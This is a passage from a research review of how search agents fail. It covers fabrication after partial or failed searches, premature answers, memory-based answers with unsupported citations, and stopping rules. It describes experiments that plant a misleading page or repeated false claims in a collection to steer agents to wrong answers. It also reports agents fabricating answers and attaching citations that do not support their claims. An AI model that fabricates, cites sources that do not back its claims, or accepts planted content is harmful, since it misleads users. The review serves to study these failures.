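A search tool that always returns five passages is more like partial data than a denial, because it gives no error and supplies material for an answer. The town-hall agent could go wrong on its second query, with most of its budget unused. The experiment stopped every run at 20 steps, so very long searches could show a different pattern.

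When agents acted without first writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% on partial success, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Instructing agents never to fabricate lowered the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, mostly on faults that came with an error message. The rate on partial success did not improve (38% before, 40% after).

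That last result suggests a limit to the status line that Sethi and colleagues recommend. A model can recognise "[REDACTED]" as unusable when it is instructed to check. But half a sales table looks like a complete one, so a model might check it and still write "OK". To detect the missing half, the model would need outside information, such as how many rows the table should have.

### Answering before the evidence is sufficient

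*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures how often search agents answer too early. Its benchmark, SeekBench, scores the evidence after each search, with one point if the result is clear and one if it contains enough information. A result with both points counts as good evidence. Human experts annotated 190 trajectories to develop the scheme, and GPT-4.1-mini then applied it to 28,493 trajectories on seven sets of questions.

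The agents all use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Other researchers had used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train four of them to search. Shao and colleagues call an answer overconfident if the agent never reached good evidence during the run. The rate of overconfident answers was 63.1% for the model without this training and 35.3% for the four trained agents combined. Among the trained agents, it ranged from 22.6% for Search-R1 to 46.1% for DeepResearcher, but Search-R1 also had the highest rate of failing to answer after reaching good evidence, at 18.7%.

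An appendix on the timing of answers gives a much higher figure: the trained agents answered overconfidently in 76.5% of trajectories before reaching sufficient evidence. The paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. They would be compatible if 35.3% is a share of all runs and 76.5% is a share of the runs that never reached good evidence, which would then be about 46% of all runs. Because that reading is unconfirmed, 35.3% is the safer figure to cite, since it comes with a definition and a breakdown by agent.

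Even 35.3% may be too low, because the judge compared each result with the query that produced it, not with the user's original question. By that standard, the town-hall run counts as having reached good evidence as soon as the query about the hall returns Hallam's name, even though the run has found nothing about his death. Four of the seven question sets require several steps like this.

Trained agents were correct 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered early, without support. The researchers had removed questions that the agents could answer without searching, so the agents could rarely use memory to make up for missing evidence.

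### Conflicting results and one false page

Search results can also give conflicting answers. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages, although each has a single answer that a careful searcher can verify. Its hardest set, Seal-0, has 111 questions that five models, including GPT-4.1, failed in all 10 to 15 attempts. The larger Seal-Hard set has 254 questions, including those in Seal-0.

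OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 43.2% on Seal-0 and 63.8% on Seal-Hard with search, compared with 15.3% and 37.8% without it, so even noisy results helped considerably. For DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model, accuracy on Seal-Hard fell from 22.4% to 11.0% when the researchers put Google results into its prompt. DeepSeek-R1 could not search again, which may be why the noise lowered its accuracy so much.

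GPT-5 is more than a year old, and its successors may well do better. Large open models still scored low in a recent test. In *Seer* (2026), an agent with 397 billion parameters answered 31.5% of Seal-0 correctly, or 40.5% when additional models helped it choose its next action. All these figures measure accuracy, not how many of the failures were false answers.

Pham and colleagues also divided Seal-Hard into questions whose search results contain no correct answer and questions whose search results mix correct and misleading ones. OpenAI's o3 answered 30.0% of the first group and 34.7% of the second correctly, while GPT-4.1 answered 18.2% and 22.2% correctly. These gaps of four or five points could be due to chance because each group has so few questions.

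*DRNoise* (2026) measures false answers more directly by adding one misleading page to a collection of documents. Its 100 tasks resemble office research. One asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records, such as certificate lists and delivery logs, lead to Brindle Components, though no document states this outright. The researchers then add a short trade review that names Orison Fabrication instead, and leave the true records in the collection.

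| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with the false page | Correct answers that switched to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

An agent that names Orison is accepting a claim that the other records refute. This isn't strictly fabrication, because one of its results does contain that answer. The design makes this mistake more likely, since only the false answer is stated directly. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a report that stated the true answer directly, GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false page present rose from 12% to 63% in the run they analysed in detail.

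In that run, the false page also made GPT-5.4 search less. Its average fell from 7.1 searches to 4.5, and the share of tasks on which it retrieved a complete chain of records fell from 45% to 16%. The agent had found at least one true record in every run, but it had retrieved a complete chain on only ten of the 68 tasks where it switched to the false answer. As with partial data, the false answers came with short searches.

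GPT-5.4 had little trouble weighing the evidence once it had all of it. When the researchers put every record into the prompt, it solved all 100 tasks without the false page and 91 with it. *EchoSpec* (2026) found a similar pattern when several pages repeated the same false claim. As the number of repetitions rose from one to eight, the share of runs that reached the original evidence fell from 53–72% to 20–31%, depending on the agent. The repeated pages filled the top search results, and agents stopped searching early as a result. With eight repetitions, agents that were not given the original evidence directly adopted the false claim 70–85% of the time.

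More searching doesn't always correct the error. In two of the three runs that *DRNoise* examines closely, the agent gave the false answer even after a record refuting it had appeared. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found that, in synthetic test worlds, accuracy did not necessarily improve when agents opened counter-evidence more often. The order of the first pieces of evidence also affected final answers more when agents had to search for the evidence than when they received it all at once.

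Instructions helped GPT-5.4 more when they described how the false page could mislead it. A general request to verify the answer and keep searching raised its accuracy with the false page present from 12% to 28%. Telling it to check any directly stated answer against the underlying records raised accuracy to 67%, but an operator would have to know in advance that misleading summaries were the problem. The page's apparent authority mattered less than one might expect. Among tasks it had previously solved, GPT-5.4 adopted the false answer on 84.0% when the page was a trade review, 82.7% when it was an official audit report, and 54.3% when it was an anonymous forum post with hedged wording.

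## Answering from memory when search finds nothing

An answer recalled from training may be true, unlike the errors above. Researchers disagree about whether the town-hall agent succeeds if it replies "1909" from memory after its searches fail.

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, train models to refuse whenever the supplied documents are insufficient. They class any answer given in that situation, including one from memory, as a hallucination. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, would accept an answer from memory, because they define a system's knowledge as whatever the retrieved passages contain plus whatever the model can reliably recall. On their definition, the system should abstain only when neither source provides the answer. Both groups study systems that retrieve documents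 once before answering, but a search agent faces the same choice.

### The case for abstaining

People often use a search agent because they want an answer they can check. If the agent answers "1909" with a link to the biographical dictionary, the user can open the entry. If it answers from memory, the user has no source to open and can't tell a correct "1909" from a misremembered "1908". Song and colleagues concede that many applications expect a model to use its memory, and they intend their rule for tasks in which every claim must be derivable from the documents.

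Models can also attach citations to answers that come from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed a value, such as a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that repeated the old value was relying on memory rather than the passages. Across six small models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims tested came from memory. In the four larger ones, 89% to 100% of those claims carried a citation, about the same share as for claims that gave the new value from the passages. None of the cited passages could have supported the remembered claims, because the old value no longer appeared in any of them.

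An automatic check of whether the passages supported each claim did no better than chance at identifying claims made from memory. For one model, those claims received higher average support scores than claims that did come from the passages. The passages in this experiment always contained an answer, so it tests whether models answer from memory despite the evidence, not whether they do so when evidence is missing. But a model that cites a passage contradicting its claim may well cite an irrelevant one after a failed search.

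Memory also goes out of date. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models about features added to the video game *Minecraft* after the cut-off date for the documents they could search. When asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides, Qwen3 32B didn't know about the item, but instead of saying so, it replied that the item wasn't recognised in the game and would therefore provide none. The correct answer is four.

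### The case for answering with the source disclosed

Always abstaining after a failed search discards correct answers that a model could give from memory. In Sun and colleagues' data, the retrieved passages lacked the answer to 4,630 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA, but LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, answered 1,978 of them (43%) correctly without any passages. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, it did so for only 105 of 1,277 such questions (8%). The share of correct answers lost by abstaining therefore depends heavily on what people ask. Thakur and colleagues, who also allow answers from memory, found that a prompt restricting models to the supplied documents made them decline many answerable questions.

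A remembered answer can also help the user look further. For someone searching burial registers for Hallam, 1909 is a good year to start with. If the agent says that the date comes from memory and that its searches didn't confirm it, the user can follow the lead without mistaking it for a confirmed date.

This depends on the agent knowing where its answer came from. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods of telling remembered claims from those based on passages. The best type of method compared the model's word probabilities with and without the passages. It ranked a remembered claim above a passage-based one about 79% of the time, where chance is 50%, but the researchers judged it too inaccurate to act on.

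It is easier to identify where an answer came from after a failed search. If a model answers "1909" and that date appears nowhere in the results, it didn't come from them, and a simple program can check that. The check can't show whether the model remembered the date or made it up, so the safest disclosure is that the searches did not support it. Some models already do something similar without being asked. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested gave the altered value from the passage, but also stated the value it remembered and objected that the source looked wrong.

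### Searching after the evidence has been removed

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company Xiaohongshu, tested how far search agents depend on memory. The researchers first gave six models, without any tools, questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research problems, and from three other test sets. The models solved 20.4% to 62.0% of the questions, depending on the model and the set. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

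The researchers then restored search but deleted every document that supported the answer. They used BrowseComp-Plus, the version with a fixed document collection, and left only irrelevant documents and misleading near-matches in the index. Every model did worse than it had with no search.

| Model | Solved without tools | Solved with search, evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
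| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Researchers traced the key information in each of the agents' search queries to where it first appeared. For every model examined, more than half of the queries came from the model's own guesses rather than from anything it had retrieved, and this share rose above 60% in later rounds. When a search returned a document supporting the answer, the evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time.

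*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents mostly guess an answer and then use search to confirm it. The query figures only weakly support this, because human researchers also try out names and dates, especially when early searches find nothing. The low use of evidence is more worrying, although an agent that came back to a document five rounds later would be counted as having ignored it.

### Lost knowledge or greater caution

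The researchers interpret the fall as search pulling agents away from correct answers, and The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* gives the same interpretation. But searching doesn't erase what a model learned in training. An agent might have recalled the right answer and then either replaced it with something from a misleading document or withheld it because it found no support. Replacing it is clearly a failure, but Song and colleagues want agents to withhold unsupported answers.

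The paper's grading model labels each response correct or incorrect and counts a response without a definite answer as incorrect, so the paper doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions.

The instructions for search would also encourage more caution. Without tools, models were told to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. With the default search prompt, they were told to avoid "unsupported speculation", and agents that reached the step or text limit had to answer from the information they had gathered. MiniMax M2.5 used the default search prompt, so the instructions could explain some of its 36.5-point fall. The Kimi models, which ended with the lowest scores, used a different prompt.

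Other studies offer some support for each explanation. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of 284 questions when forced to answer after five useless results, although on its own it answered only one of them. It still knew many of the answers but didn't give them to the user. Irrelevant passages don't always stop a model from answering. Chandradevan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 kept answering from memory, correctly on about 37% of questions whose answers were missing from the index.

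Thakur and colleagues found that a single round of retrieval made models abstain more often in 38 of 40 configurations, which fits the caution explanation. Letting the models request more passages then reduced abstention in 30 of the 40. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) supports the other explanation. It documents questions that models answered correctly from memory but incorrectly with retrieval, and suggests that an early irrelevant result can make a model abandon a correct hypothesis.

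The fall shows that agents mostly stop giving correct answers from memory when search can't confirm them, but not whether they give different answers or abstain. To find out, an experiment would need to give the same instruction about guessing in both conditions and count abstentions separately.

### Questions too recent to remember

*LiveBrowseComp* also introduces 335 questions that models could hardly answer from memory. Each depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the set was built, such as a newly disclosed software vulnerability or a minor film release. Without tools, every model tested scored below 2%.

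With search, the 11 models' average scores over four attempts on the new questions ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, but its scores show drops of 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for ByteDance's Seed 2.0. People using web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they attempted and 31% of the new ones, which suggests that the new questions aren't much harder to research.

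Much of the drop probably occurred because the models could no longer rely on memory, though the size of the drop only loosely tracks how many questions each model had answered that way. MiniMax M2.5 had answered nearly twice as many questions from memory as GLM 5.1, yet GLM 5.1's score fell slightly further (34.1 points compared with 32.4). *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) takes a similar approach with 800 questions in English and Chinese, which are built from new facts and meant to be replaced regularly as models learn the answers.

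The dispute over answering from memory is easy to settle for questions like these, because a model that is right less than 2% of the time without searching will give almost useless answers, even if it discloses that they come from memory.

### The answering threshold

In harder cases, the choice depends on how likely the remembered answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and abstaining earns 0. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

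p − c(1 − p)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, so p must be greater than c − cp. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives p(1 + c) > c, and therefore:

p > c/(1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should answer only when it is more likely than not to be right. If the harm is nine times the good, the agent needs to be more than 90% sure.

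Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose the same rule in reverse, setting the penalty from the threshold. A test's instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and each mistake would lose t/(1 − t) points. They point out that most benchmarks deduct nothing for mistakes, which makes the threshold zero, so guessing raises a model's expected score even after a search has failed.

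If an agent's answers from memory are right 40% of the time, about the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5's forced answers, answering scores better than abstaining only if the penalty *c* for a wrong answer is below 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Over 100 such questions, the agent would give 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones. It would gain 10 points with a penalty of half a point per mistake, but lose 20 with a penalty of a full point.

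Based on Sun and colleagues' figures, this limit varies widely between datasets. If LLaMA-2-13B had answered from memory whenever the passages failed, and been right only on the questions it could answer without them, answering would have been better than abstaining for any *c* below about 0.75 on TriviaQA, but only below about 0.09 on Natural Questions.

An average can also hide which questions the agent should answer. Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of being right on 50 of the 100 questions and a 10% chance on the other 50. The average is still 40%, and if each mistake loses a full point, answering everything still loses 20 points on average. If the agent answers only the 50 questions it probably knows, it will get 35 right and 15 wrong on average, a gain of 20 points.

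That gain requires the agent to know which questions it can probably answer correctly from memory. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of systems that can decline to make a prediction, calls this kind of threshold Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. It warns that the rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are estimates rather than exact probabilities. A language model's confidence in a remembered date is always an estimate, so an overconfident agent would answer too often even with the right threshold.

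### How disclosure changes the threshold

Disclosing that an answer comes from memory changes what right and wrong answers are worth. Suppose the user is writing a guidebook, and an unlabelled wrong date would lose 2 points because it would end up in print. The agent would then need to be at least 67% likely to be right, so it should withhold a date that it has only a 40% chance of remembering correctly.

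Now suppose the agent labels the date as unconfirmed. A right date might gain only 0.5 points, because the user still has to verify it, and a wrong one might lose 0.2 points, because the user wastes time checking it. The threshold becomes 0.2/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 29%, and the agent should offer the date. These values are invented, but they show that the case for offering a labeled date depends on the user paying attention to the label. If the user prints the date without checking it, a mistake still loses 2 points and the agent should abstain.

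For the town-hall question, a disclosed answer could read:

> A local-history page names the architect as Edwin Hallam (link to the page), but I couldn't find a source for the year he died. From memory, I think it was 1909, so I'd check the date before using it.

The link supports only Hallam's name, and the agent cites nothing for the date. If the agent misremembered the year as 1908, the user would still know that the date was unconfirmed.

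## Why agents keep searching after useless results

An agent doesn't have to choose between answering from memory and abstaining until it stops searching, and many agents keep searching until their budget runs out. They may fail to notice that the results are useless, expect the next search to do better, or notice and carry on anyway. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tests these explanations with a search tool that the researchers can make fail at will.

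### A search tool that fails on schedule

The questions come from HotpotQA, and each comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed to answer it. The agent can search for a page, look up a keyword in the open page, or finish by answering. It can take up to eight actions, enough to answer a two-step question after several failed searches. The researchers score an unanswered question as wrong, but the standard prompt includes neither this rule nor the action limit.

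When the tool fails, it returns a paragraph from another question's collection, so the agent sees no error message, only text about something else. There are six patterns of failure, chosen so that neither quitting at once nor always persisting is the best policy:

- The tool works throughout.
- The tool fails throughout.
- The tool fails for the first one, two or three results and then recovers (three patterns).
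- The tool works for the first two results and then fails for good.

The researchers recorded the agent's judgments, beliefs and actions separately. To get a judgment, they copied the conversation, asked the agent in the copy whether the last result was useful or useless, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the run. In another copy, they asked three of the models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. The action was whatever the agent did next in the real run.

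Four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each answered 300 questions under every pattern. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, along with the search-trained agent Search-R1, ran in fewer conditions.

### Comparing agents at the same step

Counting when agents stop would mislead about whether useless results made them stop. If the tool fails from the start, an agent that ignores its results and always answers on its sixth action will never answer after one or two useless results but will always answer after five, so the useless results appear to have made it stop. The researchers simulated such an agent and subtracted its rate of answering after one or two failures from its rate after four or five. It scored +0.50, while a simulated agent that did stop after five useless judgments scored +0.44.

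The time-matched contrast avoids this by comparing histories of the same length:

contrast = P(answers | every result so far judged useless) − P(answers | latest result judged useless, an earlier one judged useful)

Suppose an agent has seen five results. In one run it judged all five useless. In another it judged only the second useful, so its current streak of useless results is three. The contrast is the share of histories of the first kind in which agents answer, minus the share for the second kind. If agents answered in 40 of 100 histories of the first kind and 10 of 100 of the second, the contrast would be +0.30. It should be positive if agents stop because of a long streak of useless results, and is zero if they stop based only on how many results they have seen. The researchers combine the comparisons made after three, four, five and six results, and leave out the last action because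 the agent has no later chance to answer.

A negative contrast is harder to interpret because an agent with one useful result may reasonably answer from it. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect of each additional judgment that a result was useless, adjusting for earlier useful evidence.

### Accurate judgments that don't lead to stopping

Every model whose judgments the researchers recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most of the models also recognized useful results. When they first retrieved a paragraph that held a needed fact, they called it useful 77–98% of the time, except for Qwen2.5-7B, which did so 57% of the time.

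These judgments rarely led the agents to stop. With a tool that always failed, Qwen3-8B judged five results in a row useless on 292 questions and then answered only one of them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1 of 282, and the larger Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. The contrast was slightly negative for all four open models, between −0.11 and −0.02. For the three smaller ones, each additional judgment that a result was useless lowered the probability of answering by only 0.01 to 0.02. The researchers had devised the contrast after seeing earlier results on the same questions, so they registered their predictions and repeated the test on 300 new questions, where all 19 predictions held.

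Overconfidence only partly explains why agents keep searching. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances of success if it continued, but two other models rarely answered immediately even when their own estimates favoured doing so. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of 595 such decision points (5%), and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443 (11%). If the three smaller models had answered after five useless judgments, they would have been right 15–17% of the time, compared with at most 7% when they carried on. The test design favoured stopping, however, because a tool that had failed five times never recovered.

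Agents that keep searching seldom repeat the exact same query. Liu, Mao and colleagues found in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* that gpt-oss-120b issued nearly the same query twice in a row on 5.0% of its moves, and the other five agents on no more than 1.5%, excluding malformed calls. Agents that repeated themselves more tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.83, though across only six agents). Each reworded query can look reasonable by itself, even when the evidence has been removed from the index, as in *LiveBrowseComp*.

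### Do agents judge their own searches less objectively?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, offer a rival explanation. They argue that an agent becomes less objective about search results once it has written the query, which they call inertia bias. They collected 245 queries for which three annotators unanimously judged the Google results clearly irrelevant, so the right move was to search again. Each model saw the same results either as the output of its own search or as outside reference material. Almost every model was about 15% to 30% better at rejecting the results when they were presented as outside material.

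The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues measured whether a model opened one of the pages or searched again, and a model may open a page that it would call irrelevant if asked. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* asked models directly to judge the results, in a copy of the conversation that still showed the model's own query, and they were almost always right. Its failed results were also easier to recognise because they were about unrelated subjects, whereas Google results can look relevant without helping. Having written the query may therefore distort a model's judgment more when the results are borderline.

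Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a separate filter that receives the task and the search results but not the agent's full history. Removing it lowered GPT-4o's score on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, from 61.8% to 59.4%, or four questions out of 165. When the filter rejects the results, the agent rewrites the query and searches again, so the filter alone doesn't determine when the agent should leave a source.

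### What happens when agents are told more

An agent might keep searching because nobody has told it that it may answer from memory, that its actions are limited or that searches cost anything. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* added this information to the prompt. The table gives success rates averaged over the six patterns, including two conditions where the surrounding program enforces a stopping rule.

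| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 19.2% | 26.3% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Permission to use memory | 21.3% | 26.9% | 42.3% | 51.7% |
| Permission and stated budget | 32.8% | 31.2% | 46.4% | 58.1% |
| Permission and stated rule | 20.6% | 26.7% | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| Permission, budget and price per call | 32.6% | 31.7% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
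| Visible count of useless results | 36.0% | 26.6% | 42.6% | Not run |
| Enforced rule | 23.7% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 57.2% |
| Enforced rule, permission and stated budget | 37.5% | 33.7% | 47.8% | 57.8% |

Permission to answer from memory changed little for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but it made Qwen3-8B stop too soon. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

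Agents given the stated budget were told that they had eight actions and that an unanswered question would count as wrong, and a counter showed how many actions remained. Success rose for all four models, but the three smaller ones mostly waited until the deadline to answer. When the tool always failed, they gave 51–79% of their answers on the last action.

The stated rule was to answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it, with contrasts of +0.09 and +0.08. The other two models answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. In another condition, agents earned one point for a correct answer and lost 0.05 for each search or lookup. The three smaller models still answered at the deadline and did about as well as with the budget alone.

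Losing count does not seem to explain why the agents kept searching. In another condition, the program wrote each judgment and the running total into the conversation and asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering, but the contrast stayed negative for all three models tested. Qwen2.5-7B's success nearly doubled, but only because it stopped early regardless of the evidence.

An agent can do well without using the evidence to decide when to stop, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did. On 200 questions, its success rate was 51.8% unaided, 56.1% with the stated rule, 61.1% under the enforced rule and 66.3% with the stated price. With the price stated, it answered 98.5% of questions when the tool always failed, but when it stopped didn't depend on how many useless results it had seen. The researchers had fixed some formatting problems before running the two prompt conditions, which gave those conditions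 a small advantage. Even so, a good part of Haiku's endless searching seems to come from a prompt that gives it no reason to stop.

### Enforcing a stop after five useless results

Under the enforced rule, the program requires a judgment after every result and counts consecutive judgments of "useless". Any other judgment resets the count to zero. When the count reaches five, the program removes the search and lookup actions for that turn, so the agent can only finish with an answer. The researchers chose five because it worked best on 100 development questions.

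The rule produces a positive contrast by design (+0.33 to +0.37 for the open models), so the change in success rate is more informative. Success rose by 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points for the four open models, and from 50.1% to 59.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the full 300 questions. Some of this gain comes from making the agent answer at all. As a control, the researchers used a random signal that marked results useless about as often as the model did. The model's real judgments raised success by 1.1 points more than the random signal for Qwen2.5-7B, out of a total gain of 4.5 points, and by 2.1 points more for Qwen3-8B, out of a total gain of 2.6.

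A program can also do without the model's judgment when the failures are this obvious. A simple check for words shared between the question and the result did about as well overall as the model's judgments, but it did worse when failed results were on topic. In those cases, Llama-3.1-8B got 6.0% of questions right with the word check and 14.0% with its own judgments.

The success rates in the table give little reason to prefer the enforced rule to a stated budget, which did better for two of the four models. The enforced rule's advantage appears when the budget changes. The researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions and counted how many searches and lookups the agents made per question when the tool always failed.

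| Model | Stated budget, 8 actions | Stated budget, 16 actions | Enforced rule, 8 actions | Enforced rule, 16 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8 | 13.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0 | 14.4 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8 | 12.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.6 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With the stated budget, the three smaller models typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, but succeeded no more often. Under the enforced rule, the typical answering point did not change. Commercial agents often have budgets much larger than eight actions, so one that waits for the deadline could waste far more searches.

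The enforced rule adds three to five judgment calls per question. A keyword program that reads the judgment from the agent's written reasoning can replace them. For three of the four open models, the program kept success within about one point of the enforced rule. It didn't work well for Qwen2.5-7B, which seldom writes down a judgment.

### Moving to another source

An agent can also leave a failing source by switching to another one instead of answering. The researchers gave the open models a second search tool with an intact copy of the collection, and described it as slower and more expensive. When the first tool always failed, Qwen3-32B had switched by its fourth action on 95% of questions, Qwen3-8B on 73%, Qwen2.5-7B on 49% and Llama-3.1-8B on 17%. Llama-3.1-8B got 5.0% of these questions right, compared with 49.7% when the first tool worked.

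Disabling the failing tool after five of its results were judged useless raised the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B to 22.3% and that of Qwen3-8B from 36.7% to 47.7%. By then the agent had used most of its eight actions, so disabling the tool earlier might have helped more.

Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, also put the decision outside the agent. Their tracker checks after each round whether the searches still return new documents and whether the queries have become too similar. If the search has stalled, a second prompt gives the reason and a fundamentally different query. This helps when the source contains the answer but the agent's queries keep missing it, but if the answer isn't there, a new query only delays stopping.

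### Stopping here means answering

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* doesn't measure abstention, because an agent can stop only by submitting an answer, and "I don't know" counts as wrong. When forced to answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 114 of 284 questions right and did not give the correct answer on the other 170. Without that requirement, it would have answered almost none of them. For the three smaller models, which would have been right only 15–17% of the time, answering beats abstaining only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a fifth of the reward for a right one.

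Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) count abstentions separately in *DeepStress*. They replaced the search tool with a language model that writes one document per query, and in one condition every document was off topic. The agents could search up to 100 times for each of 400 questions, half from HotpotQA and half from BrowseComp-Plus. They ran OpenAI's gpt-5-mini at three levels of reasoning effort.

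| Agent | Correct | Abstained | Ran out of budget | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini, low effort | 31.2% | 44.0% | 0.0% | 24.8% |
| gpt-5-mini, medium effort | 31.2% | 23.5% | 22.0% | 23.2% |
| gpt-5-mini, high effort | 24.0% | 0.8% | 70.0% | 5.2% |
| Search-R1 | 14.5% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 79.2% |

At low effort, gpt-5-mini often stopped and said it didn't know. At high effort it almost never did, and usually searched until the program cut it off. Like o4-mini's extra search turns, the additional searches raised the cost without producing more correct answers. The agent gave far fewer wrong answers because a run that is cut off gives no answer, but the user also doesn't learn what the agent found. High effort may cause long searches even when the source is good, since the same agent ran out of budget on 32.0% of questions when every document was sound.

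In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, reasoning made Qwen3-32B more likely to stop searching. When the tool always failed, the model answered from memory on 97% of questions with its reasoning mode on, compared with 11% with it off. But reasoning did not make it better at judging when to stop. When the tool was set to recover after two failures, the model with reasoning on answered before seeing a real result on 47% of questions.

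*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* uses questions from HotpotQA, so its forced answers had an unusually good chance of being right. When every document was irrelevant, the 12 systems that Rousseau and colleagues tested still answered 35.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly on average, presumably from memory, but only 0.4% of BrowseComp-Plus questions. On questions like those in BrowseComp-Plus, forcing an answer after five useless results would almost always produce a false one.

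### Claude Sonnet 5 and harder failures

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model to base its stopping partly on the evidence without help. Its judgments weren't saved for most runs, so the researchers compared how often it answered at the same step when the tool had failed from the start with how often it answered when the tool had failed only from the third result. Sonnet was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the tool had failed from the start, with a 95% interval of 5 to 18 points. When the tool always failed, Sonnet answered 69 of 100 questions.

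The enforced rule still raised Sonnet's success with that tool from 40% to 51%. Across all six patterns, success rose only from 63.2% to 65.3%, which could be due to chance with 100 questions. The researchers tested only one model of this class, so they can't show whether more capable models are better at deciding when to stop based on the evidence.

Search-R1 is a different kind of exception. It stopped searching and answered on 29 of the 165 questions (18%) where it had judged five results in a row useless, which is more often than most other agents did. But it also judged 89% of real results useless, so its judgments are weak evidence of why it stopped.

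Paragraphs about unrelated subjects are much easier to dismiss than the near-misses that real search tools return, so the researchers ran two harder tests on the open models. In the first, the failed results were distractor paragraphs on the question's topic. The models called them useless 84–97% of the time, and after five such judgments they answered 2–23% of the questions. The second test, which is closer to an index hole, used the right pages but removed every sentence that supported the answer. The models called these pages useless 76–97% of the time, and after five such judgments they answered 5–21% of the questions.

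The gap between agents' judgment and their actions therefore persists with on-topic results, but is narrower. When the supporting sentences were missing, a stated budget helped more than the enforced rule. For example, Qwen3-32B got 35.3% of questions right with the budget and 25.3% with the rule. Partial, outdated or false results remain untested.

How well a fixed limit of five works also depends on how long failures last. In the main experiment, tools that recovered always did so within three results. When the researchers delayed recovery until after the fifth result, the rule made agents quit just before the tool began to work. Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41.0% without the rule to 19.7% with it. To choose the limit, an operator would need to know how long a source's failures typically last.

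## Calculating when to stop searching

A limit of five useless results doesn't suit every source, because the best stopping point depends on how likely the source is to hold the answer and how likely a query is to find it if it's there. Bayesian search theory, which navies and coastguards use to look for lost ships and aircraft, combines these two probabilities. Lawrence Stone's textbook *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975) sets out the theory in full. An agent with a single source, which either holds the answer or doesn't, needs only the simplest case of the theory.

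### How each failed query changes the odds

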